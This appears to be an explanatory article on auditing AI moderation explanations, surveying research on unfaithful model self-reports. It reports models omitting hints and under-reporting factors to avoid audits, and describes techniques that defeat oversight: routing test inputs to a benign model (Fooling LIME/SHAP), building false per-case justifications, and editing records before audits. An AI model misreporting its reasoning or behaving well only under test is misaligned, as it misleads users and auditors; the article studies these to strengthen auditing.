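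Gemini 3.5 Flash did best of the models on the random posts when given the full policy, with an F1 of 0.60 against 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. Gemini's precision was 0.55, so nearly half of the posts it flagged were harmless according to the human annotators. Only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts were unsafe, so these scores are sensitive to a handful of decisions.

After each verdict on a post that Bluesky had labelled, the researchers sent the model a second message asking it to justify its conclusion in two or three sentences, with exact quotations from the policy. They told it not to describe its reasoning or the alternatives it had considered. This suited the study's purpose of comparing how models interpret a policy. But the answers are justifications by design, and the researchers did not test whether they reflected how the models had reached their verdicts.

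The paper also doesn't report how often the quotations were exact. In one printed example, Qwen3.5 classified a post that heaps crude insults on one man as safe. Bluesky's policy, as worded in the researchers' prompt, permits crude language used as exaggeration if it isn't an attack on a specific person or group. The model's printed quotation leaves out that condition, even though the condition counts against the verdict. The researchers may have shortened the quotation to fit their table, so the example doesn't prove that the model misquoted the policy. A platform could easily settle such questions by searching the policy for every quotation in its logs.

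Even an exact quotation might not come from the published policy. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers wrote detailed rules with the help of another language model, drawing mainly on documentation from Hive, which supplies Bluesky's image classifier. An auditor would need to check each quotation against both the prompt and the published clause.

Two models can support opposite verdicts with relevant quotations. One post said of a government, "Kill it with fire!" Gemma 4 left the post up and quoted the policy's protection for vigorous debate, while Qwen3.5 called it a threat and quoted the ban on inciting violence. When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, two human judges agreed in 60 percent of cases on which model had the better supporting quotations, but in only 40 percent on which had made the better decision.

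Forty percent of the 177 rules in the prompt never appeared in either model's quotations. Those rules may still have affected the decisions, since a model might give weight to an exception without mentioning it. Testing whether a rule had an effect requires deleting it and running the posts again.

### What OpenAI says about gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, writes out its reasoning about the supplied policy and the content before classifying the content. OpenAI's announcement says developers can review this chain of thought to understand how the model reaches its decisions. Its documentation says access to the raw reasoning can help developers debug the system and increase trust in its decisions, but that the reasoning is meant for developers and safety staff, not general users.

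OpenAI is more cautious in the model card for gpt-oss, the general-purpose models on which it built the moderation model. The card warns that chains of thought can contain hallucinated content. It also says that OpenAI put no direct optimisation pressure on them, meaning it did not reward the models for reasoning that looked acceptable. Such rewards could teach a model to write presentable reasons while deciding on other grounds.

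For an auditor, the main advantage is that the weights are public. She can run the model herself, edit the policy or the reasoning, and see whether the verdict changes, provided the platform uses the same version. Reading the reasoning alone offers much less assurance, since a model can write clear rationales that have no basis in the policy, as Meta's model did.

A platform that withholds the raw reasoning from users has to produce a separate notice for them. If a second model condenses three paragraphs of reasoning about the Ruritanian post into one sentence, the auditor has to check whether the reasoning reflects how the first model reached its decision and whether the sentence accurately summarizes that reasoning.

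### RealGuard's audit decoder

Writing out reasons for every decision is slow. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that reasons without producing text. It feeds its internal numbers, called latent states, back into itself up to six times before it gives a label. If someone later wants a reason, a smaller model called the audit decoder writes one from the original text and the latent states. The largest version decides in about 57 milliseconds, compared with 792 for a guard model of the same size that writes its reasons first. An explanation takes another 245 milliseconds.

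The decoder learned to reproduce sentences from written rationales in the training data. Another language model, which knew the final labels, had kept only the sentences that supported each label. Training therefore rewarded the decoder for writing text that resembled a good justification, and included no check on which features had driven the guard model's decision.

The researchers used a large language model to evaluate the explanations with two tests. In the label recovery test, the evaluator inferred the label from the explanation and could consult the original exchange. In the acceptability test, it judged whether the explanation fitted the exchange and gave enough support for a judgment. People reviewed 386 explanations under the same criteria and agreed with the evaluator about 95 percent of the time on both tests. The table shows the results for the largest guard model and for a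 decoder that received no latent states.

| What the decoder received | Label recovery (F1) | Acceptable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Text and latent states | 83.9 | 87.7% |
| Latent states only | 82.1 | 59.0% |
| Text only | 82.3 | 83.8% |

The text-only decoder had no access to the guard model's computation, yet it came within 2 points on label recovery and 4 on acceptability. An explanation can therefore do well on both tests without any information about how the guard model decided. When the decoder had the latent states but not the text, it could still recover the label, but it often wrote explanations that didn't fit the case. This suggests that the latent states carry more information about the label than about the reasons for it.

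In one published failure, a user asked, "Is digoxen fatal?" and the assistant replied that it was not. The user presumably meant digoxin, a heart medicine that can kill in an overdose. The guard model wrongly labelled the reply harmless, and the decoder's explanation was that the reply provided factual information without negative implications. A reviewer who didn't know the drug would find nothing wrong with this explanation, and even one who did wouldn't learn from it why the guard model had made the mistake. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation's usefulness to reviewers doesn't show that it is causally faithful.

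### Why recovering the label doesn't reveal the cause

A template that adds "because it attacks people on the basis of their national origin" to every removal would get a perfect score for label recovery, because any reader could infer the verdict from it. It would get that score for both the model that responds to attacks and the faulty model that responds to the word "Ruritanian".

A true explanation can be worse than a false one at helping a reader predict the model's verdict. When the faulty model removes the bakery owner's post, the true reason is "the post mentions Ruritania". A reader given that reason would probably guess "keep", since mentioning a country breaks no rule. If she were given the false reason "the post is hostile to Ruritanians", she would guess "remove", which matches the verdict.

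The published test for RealGuard is even weaker evidence of what caused a verdict, because it compares the recovered label with the correct label in the dataset rather than with the guard model's own verdict. An explanation that contradicted a wrong verdict would count as a success. If an auditor used label recovery at all, she would have to compare the recovered label with the actual verdict and treat the result as a check for contradictions between the reason and the decision.

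### Will a model stand by its reasons?

Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, questioned models about their own explanations. They used three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model, on texts from five toxicity datasets. The questioning had three stages:

1. The model says whether a text is toxic and lists its reasons.
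2. The model receives its own list and says whether the decision needs any further reasons.
3. If it called the text toxic, it receives one reason at a time and says whether that reason is enough. If it called the text harmless, it receives the list with one reason missing and says whether it needs another.

The largest Llama model confirmed its complete list of reasons in more than 90 percent of cases. The 8-billion-parameter version labeled its list complete in about 40 to 60 percent of cases, but generated more reasons at least 80 percent of the time. Ministral labeled its list sufficient only three times across all the datasets.

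For toxic texts, the score in the third stage is

reason sufficiency = w × C × (1 − I).

Here w is 1 if the model rates the single reason as enough, 0.5 if it rates it as doubtful and 0.1 if it rates it as not enough. C is the model's confidence in that rating, and I is higher when the model confidently adds reasons that differ from its others. The 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged about 0.36, partly because it kept adding reasons after rating one as enough. The largest Llama averaged about 0.10, mostly because it rated single reasons as not enough.

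That answer may often have been correct. The researchers assume that each reason for calling a text toxic should be sufficient alone, but under the clause on national origin, a model that lists "the post refers to Ruritanians" as one of its reasons should say that this reason is not enough. The second stage is a fairer test, although asking whether anything is missing may prompt the models to add something.

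Consistency is also easier to achieve than faithfulness, since the faulty Ruritanian model could cite an attack on national origin whenever asked. Inconsistency is the more useful finding, because two conflicting lists of reasons can't both be a complete account of one decision. Mothilal and colleagues tested fairly small models from 2024, so the rates they found are weak evidence about current ones, but an auditor could put the same questions to whatever model a platform uses.

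### Longer reasons for wrong decisions

An explanation's style may also reveal something about the decision. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that detects hate speech in English, French and Greek and explains why it flagged a text. One part searches for listed derogatory terms and uses a language model to judge whether they are offensive in context. Another uses a language model to find attacks on people's identities. If both parts flag a text, a further call to the model merges their explanations, so the final wording comes from a step that made neither decision.

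Eighteen people with experience in areas such as hate speech and digital rights labelled 1,600 tweets and rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The table shows the results when the system used Claude Sonnet 3.7.

| Language | Flagged tweets that were hate speech | Quality of the reasons | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92% | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| French | 96% | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Greek | 75% | 3.35 | 4.12 |

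In Greek, where a quarter of the flags were wrong, the model's explanations declined more in quality than in fluency. Liartis and colleagues observed that explanations of misclassified texts tended to include extra information to justify the decision, some of it irrelevant or excessive. In some comments, annotators also said that explanations exaggerated a text's toxicity.

The researchers give no rate for this and don't compare the length of explanations for right and wrong decisions, so the pattern is worth investigating but isn't yet a reliable warning sign. A platform could test it by comparing the length of explanations for decisions reversed on appeal with those for decisions it upheld. If the explanations for reversed decisions were longer, an auditor could sample more heavily from long explanations. The pattern would also be bad for users, because the removals they had the best grounds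 to contest would come with the most elaborate justifications.

### What models leave out

The clearest evidence against trusting self-reports comes from experiments in which researchers know that something changed the model's answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option (A). This made the models more likely to choose (A) on new questions. When (A) was wrong, they justified it on other grounds in their step-by-step reasoning and almost never mentioned the pattern.

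Models trained to reason at length also leave out some of what influenced their answers. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues inserted hints into questions, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 percent. Both models are now old, and newer ones may disclose more.

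This experiment is easy to adapt to moderation. Suppose the platform's prompt includes the line "40 users reported this post". An auditor runs a borderline post with and without the line, and the verdict changes from "keep" to "remove" when the line is included. If the model's reasons mention only national origin, they omit a factor that changed the verdict. The post's author might well have contested that factor, for instance by showing that the reports came from an organised campaign.

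Such an experiment can prove that an explanation is incomplete, but a model that passes could still leave out of its explanation a factor the auditor didn't think to vary. The faulty Ruritanian model would pass a test that varied user reports if those reports didn't affect its decisions.

### What models can report

Other experiments suggest that models have some knowledge of how they decide. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options such as apartments or loans according to randomly generated weights. A model might learn, for example, to value quiet surroundings twice as much as natural light. The researchers then asked the models how much weight they gave each attribute, and the answers matched the trained weights with some accuracy. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from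 common sense. Further training on accurate reports made the models' answers more accurate, including those about decisions the researchers had not trained them to make.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. On 7,000 altered versions of questions about health, business and ethics, the models' explanations improved predictions by 11 to 37 percent on a normalised scale. Explanations by other models helped less, even when those models were stronger. This is important evidence for self-reports, because if models were only offering plausible justifications, a stronger model's explanations should have helped just as much.

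Across the models, 5 to 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading. If the same rates applied to a million removals, 50,000 to 150,000 users would receive such an explanation.

These findings are compatible with the omissions, because Plunkett and colleagues asked about specific factors, whereas the hint experiments left the content of the explanation open. A model might be able to identify user reports as a factor when asked about them and still omit them from a paragraph about policy. An auditor should therefore request a general explanation and also ask about particular factors, for example "How much did the word 'Ruritanian' contribute to this decision?" She would then have to check the answer by changing the word.

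Training could improve a moderation model's written reasons, but they would still need checking. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns against placing unwarranted trust in a model's self-explanations, even after the model has been trained with the paper's own method.

### Turning a reason into a prediction

Mayne and colleagues' approach to checking written reasons is practical for an auditor because it requires only the ability to run more posts through the model. Suppose observers who see only the Ruritanian post and its verdict correctly predict the model's verdict on 70 of 100 new posts. When they also see the model's written reason, they get 76 right. That gain of 6 is 20 percent of the 30 needed for perfect prediction.

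If the faulty model gave the reason "it attacks people on the basis of their national origin", observers would expect it to leave up "Ruritanian landlords are wonderful", but it would remove the post. Their score might fall from 70 to 64, a gain of minus 20 percent. The result depends on which posts are in the test. If all 100 attacked Ruritanians, the false reason would predict the faulty model's verdicts perfectly.

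Where a platform grants access to the model's internals, the auditor can test the stated reason more directly. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) identifies the key concepts in a model's explanation and tests inside the model whether they influence its prediction. For the Ruritanian post, the auditor would find the model's internal representation of "an attack on a national group", suppress it, and see whether the verdict changed. This would be a much stronger check than CLoVE's verifier, which only checks whether a concept fits the important words. But it depends on finding the right representation, because if the auditor suppressed the wrong one, a faithful explanation would appear false.

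## Can a platform give misleading explanations without being caught?

A language model can write a false reason, and a verifier model can approve it, without anyone intending to deceive. But the platform also has an interest in which explanations it gives. If it told the bakery owner that its model removes almost any post mentioning Ruritania, she would win her appeal, and other Ruritanians would have grounds to complain. The platform also builds the model, picks the method used to explain it and often supplies the data for both.

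*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this situation from cooperative ones, such as engineers looking for faults in their own model. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the most informative explanation, but a bank explaining a refused loan or a platform explaining a removed post has reason to prefer the explanation that is hardest to contest.

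### Several explanations for one decision

Bordt and colleagues argue that a company rarely needs to lie, because one decision usually has many defensible explanations. The company can influence which explanation is produced by choosing the explanation method, its settings, the exact model, and the reference data that some methods compare the input with. Their experiments use tabular data about people or patients, not text.

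Four common explanation methods ranked the same 12 features very differently for one person and one model. In a dataset of German borrowers, there were more than 100 different ways to reverse the decision about each person. Explanations can also differ between equally accurate models. Two models trained on diabetes data agreed on 94 percent of their predictions, but their explanations differed for a case on which they agreed.

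The platform in the Ruritanian example has the same freedom. For the model that responds to attacks on nationalities, deleting either "Ruritanian" or "parasites" would have kept the post up. The platform can truthfully cite either word, and it will probably cite the insult.

A platform can also mislead through its choice of reference data. SHAP, another widely used method, divides a score among the features by comparing the input with reference examples. Suppose the faulty model responds to the word "Ruritanian", and the platform uses only posts about Ruritania as reference examples. Every example contains the word, so the word can't explain any difference in score and gets a weight of zero. If the examples covered all countries, the word would get nearly all the weight.

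Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Some stated reasons can still be better than others. If a platform claims that a post would have scored below 0.80 without the word "parasites", anyone with access to the model can check the claim. Bordt and colleagues' argument is therefore a much stronger objection to a legal duty to give "the" reason for a decision than to a duty to make a specific, testable claim.

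### When the auditor chooses the method

An auditor could pick the method, the settings and the reference data before seeing any results, and then run the method on the platform's model. That would leave the platform with only one of its four choices, which model to build.

Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner with this much access to ignore the company's explanations and test its decisions directly, for instance by comparing outcomes for different groups on her own data. They give the same advice for an examiner who can also read the source code and the training data. That examiner could confirm that the company had implemented LIME properly, but she would struggle to argue that it should have chosen a different, equally accurate model with less flattering explanations.

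Bordt and colleagues call the company's explanations "useless" once an examiner can query the model. That goes too far for content moderation, because Article 17 of the DSA makes giving a reason a duty in itself, so an auditor has to examine the reason given. She can also use it to choose her tests. If a post was reportedly removed for attacking people's national origin, she can submit harmless posts about the same nationality. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, but insist that she design and run them herself. That narrower point is persuasive, though a platform can also build a model with the auditor's tests in mind.

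### A model that behaves well only under test

LIME and SHAP both learn about a model by feeding it altered inputs, many of which look nothing like real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a company could exploit this:

1. Start with a biased model, such as one that decides purely by race.
2. Build a second, harmless model that ignores race.
3. Alter real records in the way LIME or SHAP would, and train a detector to tell the altered records from the real ones.
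4. Send every input that looks real to the biased model, and everything else to the harmless one.

Real people then receive biased decisions, while the explanation method mostly sees the harmless model and describes that.

Slack and colleagues tested this attack on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German borrowers. The biased models used only race for the defendants and communities, and only gender for the borrowers. The researchers counted the attack as a success when a harmless feature replaced race or gender as the most important feature in the explanation.

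| Data | Success against LIME | Success against SHAP | Biased decisions preserved in the attack on SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Borrowers | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The attack on LIME preserved all the biased decisions. On the communities data, the attack on SHAP hid race in every explanation, but one decision in four no longer matched the biased model's. When the harmless model used two features instead of one, the success rate against SHAP fell to 67 percent on the defendants data and 71 percent on the communities data.

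Changing LIME's settings did not expose the attack, but switching to SHAP exposed a model built to fool LIME. An auditor therefore has a better chance of catching the attack if she does not announce which method she will use. The detector also has to be fairly good, with an F1 score of about 0.8 or more, to fool LIME reliably.

Slack and colleagues did not test this on text, but LIME deletes words, and the broken sentences this leaves should be easy to detect. A platform could send these broken sentences to a well-behaved classifier and real posts to the faulty one, and LIME would then report that "parasites" mattered. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests would be vulnerable to the same trick, because they also delete words and score what remains.

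Complete sentences are a better test. "Ruritanian landlords are wonderful" looks like a real post, so the detector would pass it to the faulty model, which would remove it. An auditor can make detection harder by changing one word in real users' posts and submitting them the same way users do. *SHLIME* (2025) looks instead for a way to protect the explanation methods themselves. Building such a detector also exposes a platform to legal risk, because the detector has to exist somewhere in the system and, as Bordt and colleagues note, a code review could in principle find some attacks of this kind.

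### False reasons that a single answer can't expose

A user can't review any code and sees only one decision and one reason for it. Le Merrer and Tredan (2020), in *Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem*, compare her to someone turned away from a club by a bouncer who discriminates by skin colour but says the reason is her shoes.

In one attack, the company first makes its decision with a model that uses a forbidden feature. It then builds a second model for this one person that ignores the forbidden feature but reaches the same decision. The company explains the second model and presents that explanation as the reason for the original decision. Many such models exist because, with only two possible decisions, exactly half of all models that ignore the forbidden feature reach the decision the company needs.

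In one of their examples, a club admits people in disguise if they are under 60 and refuses them if they are older. It tells the older guest that disguised people are not allowed in, and the younger guest that they are. Neither can find anything wrong with the reason, because it fits the decision and the facts of their case. The club's model is a decision tree, which people generally consider easy to explain. Bordt and colleagues expect simple, interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but that is little help to a person who never sees the model.

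If the two guests compare their experiences, they have what Le Merrer and Tredan call an incoherent pair, meaning two cases that match in every permitted feature but end in different decisions. In moderation, the Ruritanian baker and a Freedonian baker would form such a pair if their advertisements differed only in nationality and the platform removed only one.

Le Merrer and Tredan tested how hard these pairs are to find. They trained 30 small neural networks on the German borrower data, took 50 profiles that the networks had not seen, and swapped in other people's values for four sensitive features. Changing sex and marital status reversed 0.27 percent of decisions, and changing all four features together reversed 4.25 percent. They report that a tester would need between 160 and 2,555 pairs to be 99 percent confident of finding an incoherent one, but those numbers correspond to 99.9 percent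 confidence. At 99 percent, the same rates imply about 110 to 1,700 pairs, still far more than one user could try.

The number depends on how strongly the hidden feature affects decisions. The faulty Ruritanian model is an easy case, because swapping "Ruritanian" for "Freedonian" in almost any harmless sentence would expose it. A model that secretly relied on the age of the account or the number of user reports would be much harder to expose, since outsiders may not know that the model receives this information and often can't vary it. A platform can also limit how many posts a tester may submit.

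An incoherent pair is strong evidence, but it doesn't always show deceit. A language model may give different verdicts on the same post between runs, or the platform may have changed its threshold between the two decisions. A tester should submit both posts several times, close together, before accusing the platform of lying.

### How many notices would users have to pool?

Instead of submitting test posts, users could collect their notices and look for explanations that don't fit the decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how much data this would take. Their auditor receives a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and explanation for each. She can't choose the cases or run the model on anything else.

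They treat a local explanation as a simple rule and the region where it is supposed to hold. For the Ruritanian post, the rule might be "remove" and the region all posts that pair a nationality with the word "parasites". An explanation is bad if its rule gives a different result from the model in more than a chosen share of the cases in its region, say 10 percent. The auditor has to estimate what fraction of all the explanations are bad.

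To judge one explanation, she needs other cases from the same region. If only one post in a million falls within it, a sample of a million posts will contain about one. The share of all cases that falls in the smallest region is called the locality, λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing method there is some model and some set of explanations for which the auditor's estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time if her sample is no larger than

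n = 1 / (2592 × λ^(1 − 8ε)),

where ε is the larger of the two margins of error she allows. The table uses a margin of 0.01.

| Share of posts in each region (λ) | Posts needed to expect ten in one region | Sample size at which the theorem still guarantees trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10 million | about 130 |
| 1 in a billion | 10 billion | about 74,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 10 trillion | about 42 million |

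The last column is much lower because it is a cautious guarantee about the worst case. The middle column is closer to what an auditor would face when checking a particular explanation. Both grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, as does the number of cases that suffices for an auditing method described in a second theorem.

Regions can be this small. In one constructed example, any explanation that uses a linear rule inside a ball-shaped region is either wrong on at least a sixth of the region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that share is less than one case in a billion.

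The first theorem doesn't transfer directly to posts, because it assumes that at least one feature varies continuously, like a patient's weight, and a list of the words in a post has no such feature. The difficulty remains, however, because very few users write near-copies of the Ruritanian post. A platform that wanted to avoid scrutiny would therefore favour narrow explanations. "We removed this post because of these words in this combination" is nearly impossible to refute from other people's notices, whereas "We remove insults aimed at a nationality" covers so many posts that a modest collection of notices could contain several that contradict it.

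An auditor who can write her own posts and run them through the model avoids this problem, because she can produce as many posts from the region as she needs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs this kind of additional access to check the explanations, so groups of users or campaigners who have only decisions and explanations can't do it. Even with good data, passing their check would be a minimum requirement, since a rule can match the model's decisions in its region and still mislead people in other ways.

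### Checking only the factors that the model declares

Even an auditor with access to the model can run only a limited number of tests, and so has to choose which of the factors that might have influenced a decision to vary. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an obvious plan, starting with the factors listed as important in the explanation, rewards a model for leaving factors out of its explanation.

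One paper describes the audit as a game. A model answers a question and gives each factor a number from 0 to 1 for how much it mattered. The auditor picks some of the factors, replaces each one several times, and records how often the answer changes. For each factor tested, the model loses points equal to the squared difference between the number it gave and the share of replacements that changed the answer, and it loses no points for factors the auditor doesn't test.

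Suppose that replacing the nationality in a post would reverse the verdict half the time, and so would replacing the insult. An accurate explanation lists 0.5 for both. The auditor tries three replacements, so she measures 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, never exactly 0.5. The accurate explanation therefore loses 0.083 points on average from random error alone. An explanation that lists 0 for both factors is never checked and loses nothing. The incentive to list 0 comes entirely from this random error, so it disappears for factors that always or never change the verdict.

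Zhang and colleagues first calculated what a perfectly calculating agent would do, using measurements from 4,000 cases.

| How the auditor chooses factors to check | Factors the agent reports truthfully |
|---|---|
| In proportion to declared importance | 63.1% |
| The same, with a bonus for each declared factor she checks | 36.5% |
| Independently of what the agent declares | 100% |
| 10% independently, the rest by declared importance | about 98% |

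Under the first rule, the agent declared the remaining factors irrelevant. The bonus was meant to discourage silence, but the agent responded by exaggerating factors that had no influence. Reserving a tenth of the checks for factors chosen without regard to the report solved nearly the whole problem without additional tests.

The 10 percent figure doesn't apply to every case. In the example with nationality and insult, where the auditor checks one factor per post, honesty is better for the platform than complete silence only if she reserves more than 25 percent of her checks. If she makes ten replacements per factor instead of three, random error shrinks and the threshold falls to about 9 percent. An auditor should therefore work out the share to reserve from the kind of decisions she is examining.

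The researchers then tested five commercial language models: Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.7-Plus, Qwen3.6-Plus, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used 200 problems from each of four benchmarks, covering social bias (BBQ), school mathematics (GSM8K), questions that draw on several paragraphs (HotpotQA) and yes-or-no reasoning (StrategyQA). Each model chose from a menu of possible reports. When the menu listed each report's expected reward, the models nearly always chose silence under the first rule and the truthful report under the independent rule. When the researchers only described the audit rule, the models chose the truthful report under the independent rule much less often.

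The first result is weak evidence of scheming. The prompt told the models to pick the option with the highest reward shown, so the result mainly shows that they can read a table. In repeated games with feedback on their scores, the models moved in the predicted direction, but less strongly. For now, the platform's staff are the greater concern. They know how the auditor works, can do the same calculation, and decide how the model or the notice template reports reasons.

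In one case from the study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro read that Helen had done badly on the mathematics part of a job interview and John had done well, and answered that John was good at maths. The answer changed when the researchers altered the candidates' identities, but the model had rated the importance of identity as 0. An auditor who relied on the model's report would not have checked whether identity affected the answer.

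In the Ruritanian case, an auditor with 1,000 tests might spend 900 on the factors named in the notices and 100 on factors drawn at random from a list that includes nationality, user reports and account age. The auditor should compile that list herself from the system's inputs, because a random draw can't select a factor that the platform kept off the list. She also needs some tests that change two factors together, because Zhang and colleagues' single-factor tests can miss joint effects.

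### Proving that an explanation came from a particular model

A platform could also show the auditor one model and use another for its users, or replace the model after the audit. Cryptography offers some protection without forcing the platform to publish its model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) combines two existing tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. To make a commitment, the platform publishes a string of characters that fixes the model's weights without revealing them, so it can't later pass off different weights as the original ones. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement about secret data is true without disclosing the data.

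For a removed post, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The platform commits to its model and to the settings of LIME before any posts arrive.
2. The user or auditor submits the post together with a random number. The platform combines it with a secret number it committed to earlier, and the result determines which altered copies LIME uses. Neither side can pick convenient ones.
3. The platform returns the model's output, the explanation and a proof.
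4. The user or auditor checks the proof, which passes only if the platform ran LIME correctly on the committed model.

In tests on small neural networks, generating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes, checking it took 0.12 seconds, and the proof was 13 kilobytes. Those figures date from early 2025, and the networks were far smaller than the language models platforms now use. Even at 1.5 minutes each, proofs for a million removals would occupy one server for almost three years. But because the platform can't change the committed model afterwards, it could limit its proofs to the decisions an auditor selects. Proofs for 300 removals would take seven and a half hours.

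A valid proof guarantees that the platform calculated the explanation as promised, but not that the explanation is faithful. A platform could train a single network to behave like Slack and colleagues' combination of a biased model, a harmless model and a detector, commit to it, and supply valid proofs of innocent explanations indefinitely. The platform could also pick LIME settings that produce flattering explanations before it makes this commitment, so the auditor should choose the settings.

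The proof also extends only as far as the model's output, the score of 0.91. It does not cover a reviewer's later decision, and it covers the 0.80 threshold only if the platform commits to that too.

The proof also doesn't cover how the platform trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) covers training separately for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. It lets a company prove that a committed model came from running a stated training procedure on a committed dataset, without revealing the model or the data. With such a proof, an auditor could be sure that the platform hadn't altered the model by hand after training. She would still have to read the labels to find out whether nearly every post containing "Ruritanian" was marked as hateful.

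## What other evidence does an auditor need beside the explanation?

To test an explanation, an auditor usually has to run the Ruritanian post through the system that removed it again. A year later, the platform may have retrained the classifier, raised the threshold to 0.95 and deleted the post, leaving the auditor with nothing to check the explanation against.

### What a platform has to keep

To re-run the decision, the auditor needs the platform to have kept:

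- the post as the model received it, with any earlier messages, images or account data that the model also received
- the version of the model and, if another company hosts it, the service and the date
- the version of the policy and the complete prompt or, for a classifier that never sees the policy, the guidelines used to label its training data
- the score, the threshold and the software rule that turned them into a removal
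- any human intervention, including what the reviewer saw and decided
- the explanation, with the method, settings, random numbers and reference data that produced it, and any concepts that a verifier model rejected

An auditor needs the context of a post, which is easy to lose. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reply that says "yes, let's do that", which looks harmless until the auditor reads the antisemitic messages before it. The auditor also needs the concepts the verifier rejected, because someone who sees only the accepted ones can't tell a strict verifier from one that accepts everything.

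Platforms may buy some of these components from other companies. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a compliance guide for a different field, asks whether a company's logs record each call to an outside AI component, along with the component's version and output.

A language model may respond differently to the same post, even when the auditor has a complete record of the original decision. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, reanalysed an experiment in which four models each approved or declined the same 50 cases three times, at a setting meant to minimise randomness. The decision varied in 4 of the 200 combinations of model and case, and the wording of the reasons varied in 64. An auditor should therefore run a post through the model several times before concluding that the log is wrong, and shouldn't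 treat a reworded reason as a sign of deceit.

### What current statements of reasons lack

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes ten questions that a decision record should answer so that a later reader can explain the decision, see its limits, repeat it and challenge it. Brandes, an independent researcher, checked whether the DSA Transparency Database has fields for the answers, then graded 25 real statements from 25 platforms. The last column of the table gives invented answers for the Ruritanian post.

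| Question | Does the form have a field for it? | Full answers in 25 statements | The Ruritanian post |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did someone claim, and who? | In part | 7 | The classifier flagged an attack on national origin |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | No | 0 | The post might be a complaint about landlords |
| On what material did the platform decide? | Yes | 7 | The text alone |
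| Who or what decided? | Yes | 25 | Software, with no reviewer |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Yes | 7 | The clause on national origin, because of an insult and a call for expulsion |
| What was the outcome, where and for how long? | Yes | 25 | Permanent removal across the EU |
| What does the decision not establish? | In part | 0 | That the post is illegal |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | No | 1 | The clause remains in force |
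| Can anyone repeat it, and which parts can't they repeat? | No | 0 | Yes, with the stored classifier and threshold |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | No | 0 | Through the platform's appeal form |

Having a field for information doesn't guarantee that platforms will provide it. In 18 of the 25 statements, or 24 under a stricter reading, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another admitted that it didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of its decision so that the upload would work.

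The sample is small, 23 of the statements came from a single day, and a language model graded them before Brandes checked the grades. The findings about the form are firmer, because anyone can compare its 35 fields with the ten questions. The DSA requires information about appeals in the notice to the user, so leaving it out of the public record is not a breach. For an audit, the most serious gap concerns the ninth question, because nobody can repeat a decision from a public record that omits the model version and the threshold.

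A complete record can still be false. Brandes rewrote an invented record to make a split vote look unanimous, and the altered record passed all four of the paper's automatic checks. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners that included an account of records being changed in bulk before an audit and changed back afterwards.

A platform can make it harder to edit its decision records undetected by sending an outside party a digest of each record on the day of the decision. A digest is a short string computed from the record that no longer matches if anyone edits the record. It doesn't reveal entries that were false from the start. To find those, the auditor needs a second record that the moderation team doesn't control, such as the server's log of the model's outputs.

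### When the verifier no longer exists

The verifier model that approved an explanation may no longer be available by the time of the audit. Ku and Siddiqui report on 22 retirements of commercial models at three providers, with a median of 16.4 months between release and retirement. If content was removed in the first week of a yearly audit period, when the verifier was five months old, the verifier would be about 17 months old at the end of the period, which is past that median.

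A platform that rents its verifier can't keep a copy of it. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) describes such a company, which has no access to the weights and whose vendor may update the model behind the service. Ku and Siddiqui point out that even the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't require providers to keep a working copy of the model, though they do require them to keep documentation for ten years and logs for at least six months.

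Suppose the platform's log shows that the verifier accepted the concept "attack on a national group". If the verifier is no longer available, the auditor can confirm that entry but can't measure how often the verifier accepted false concepts. Testing its replacement would only measure the replacement's error rate.

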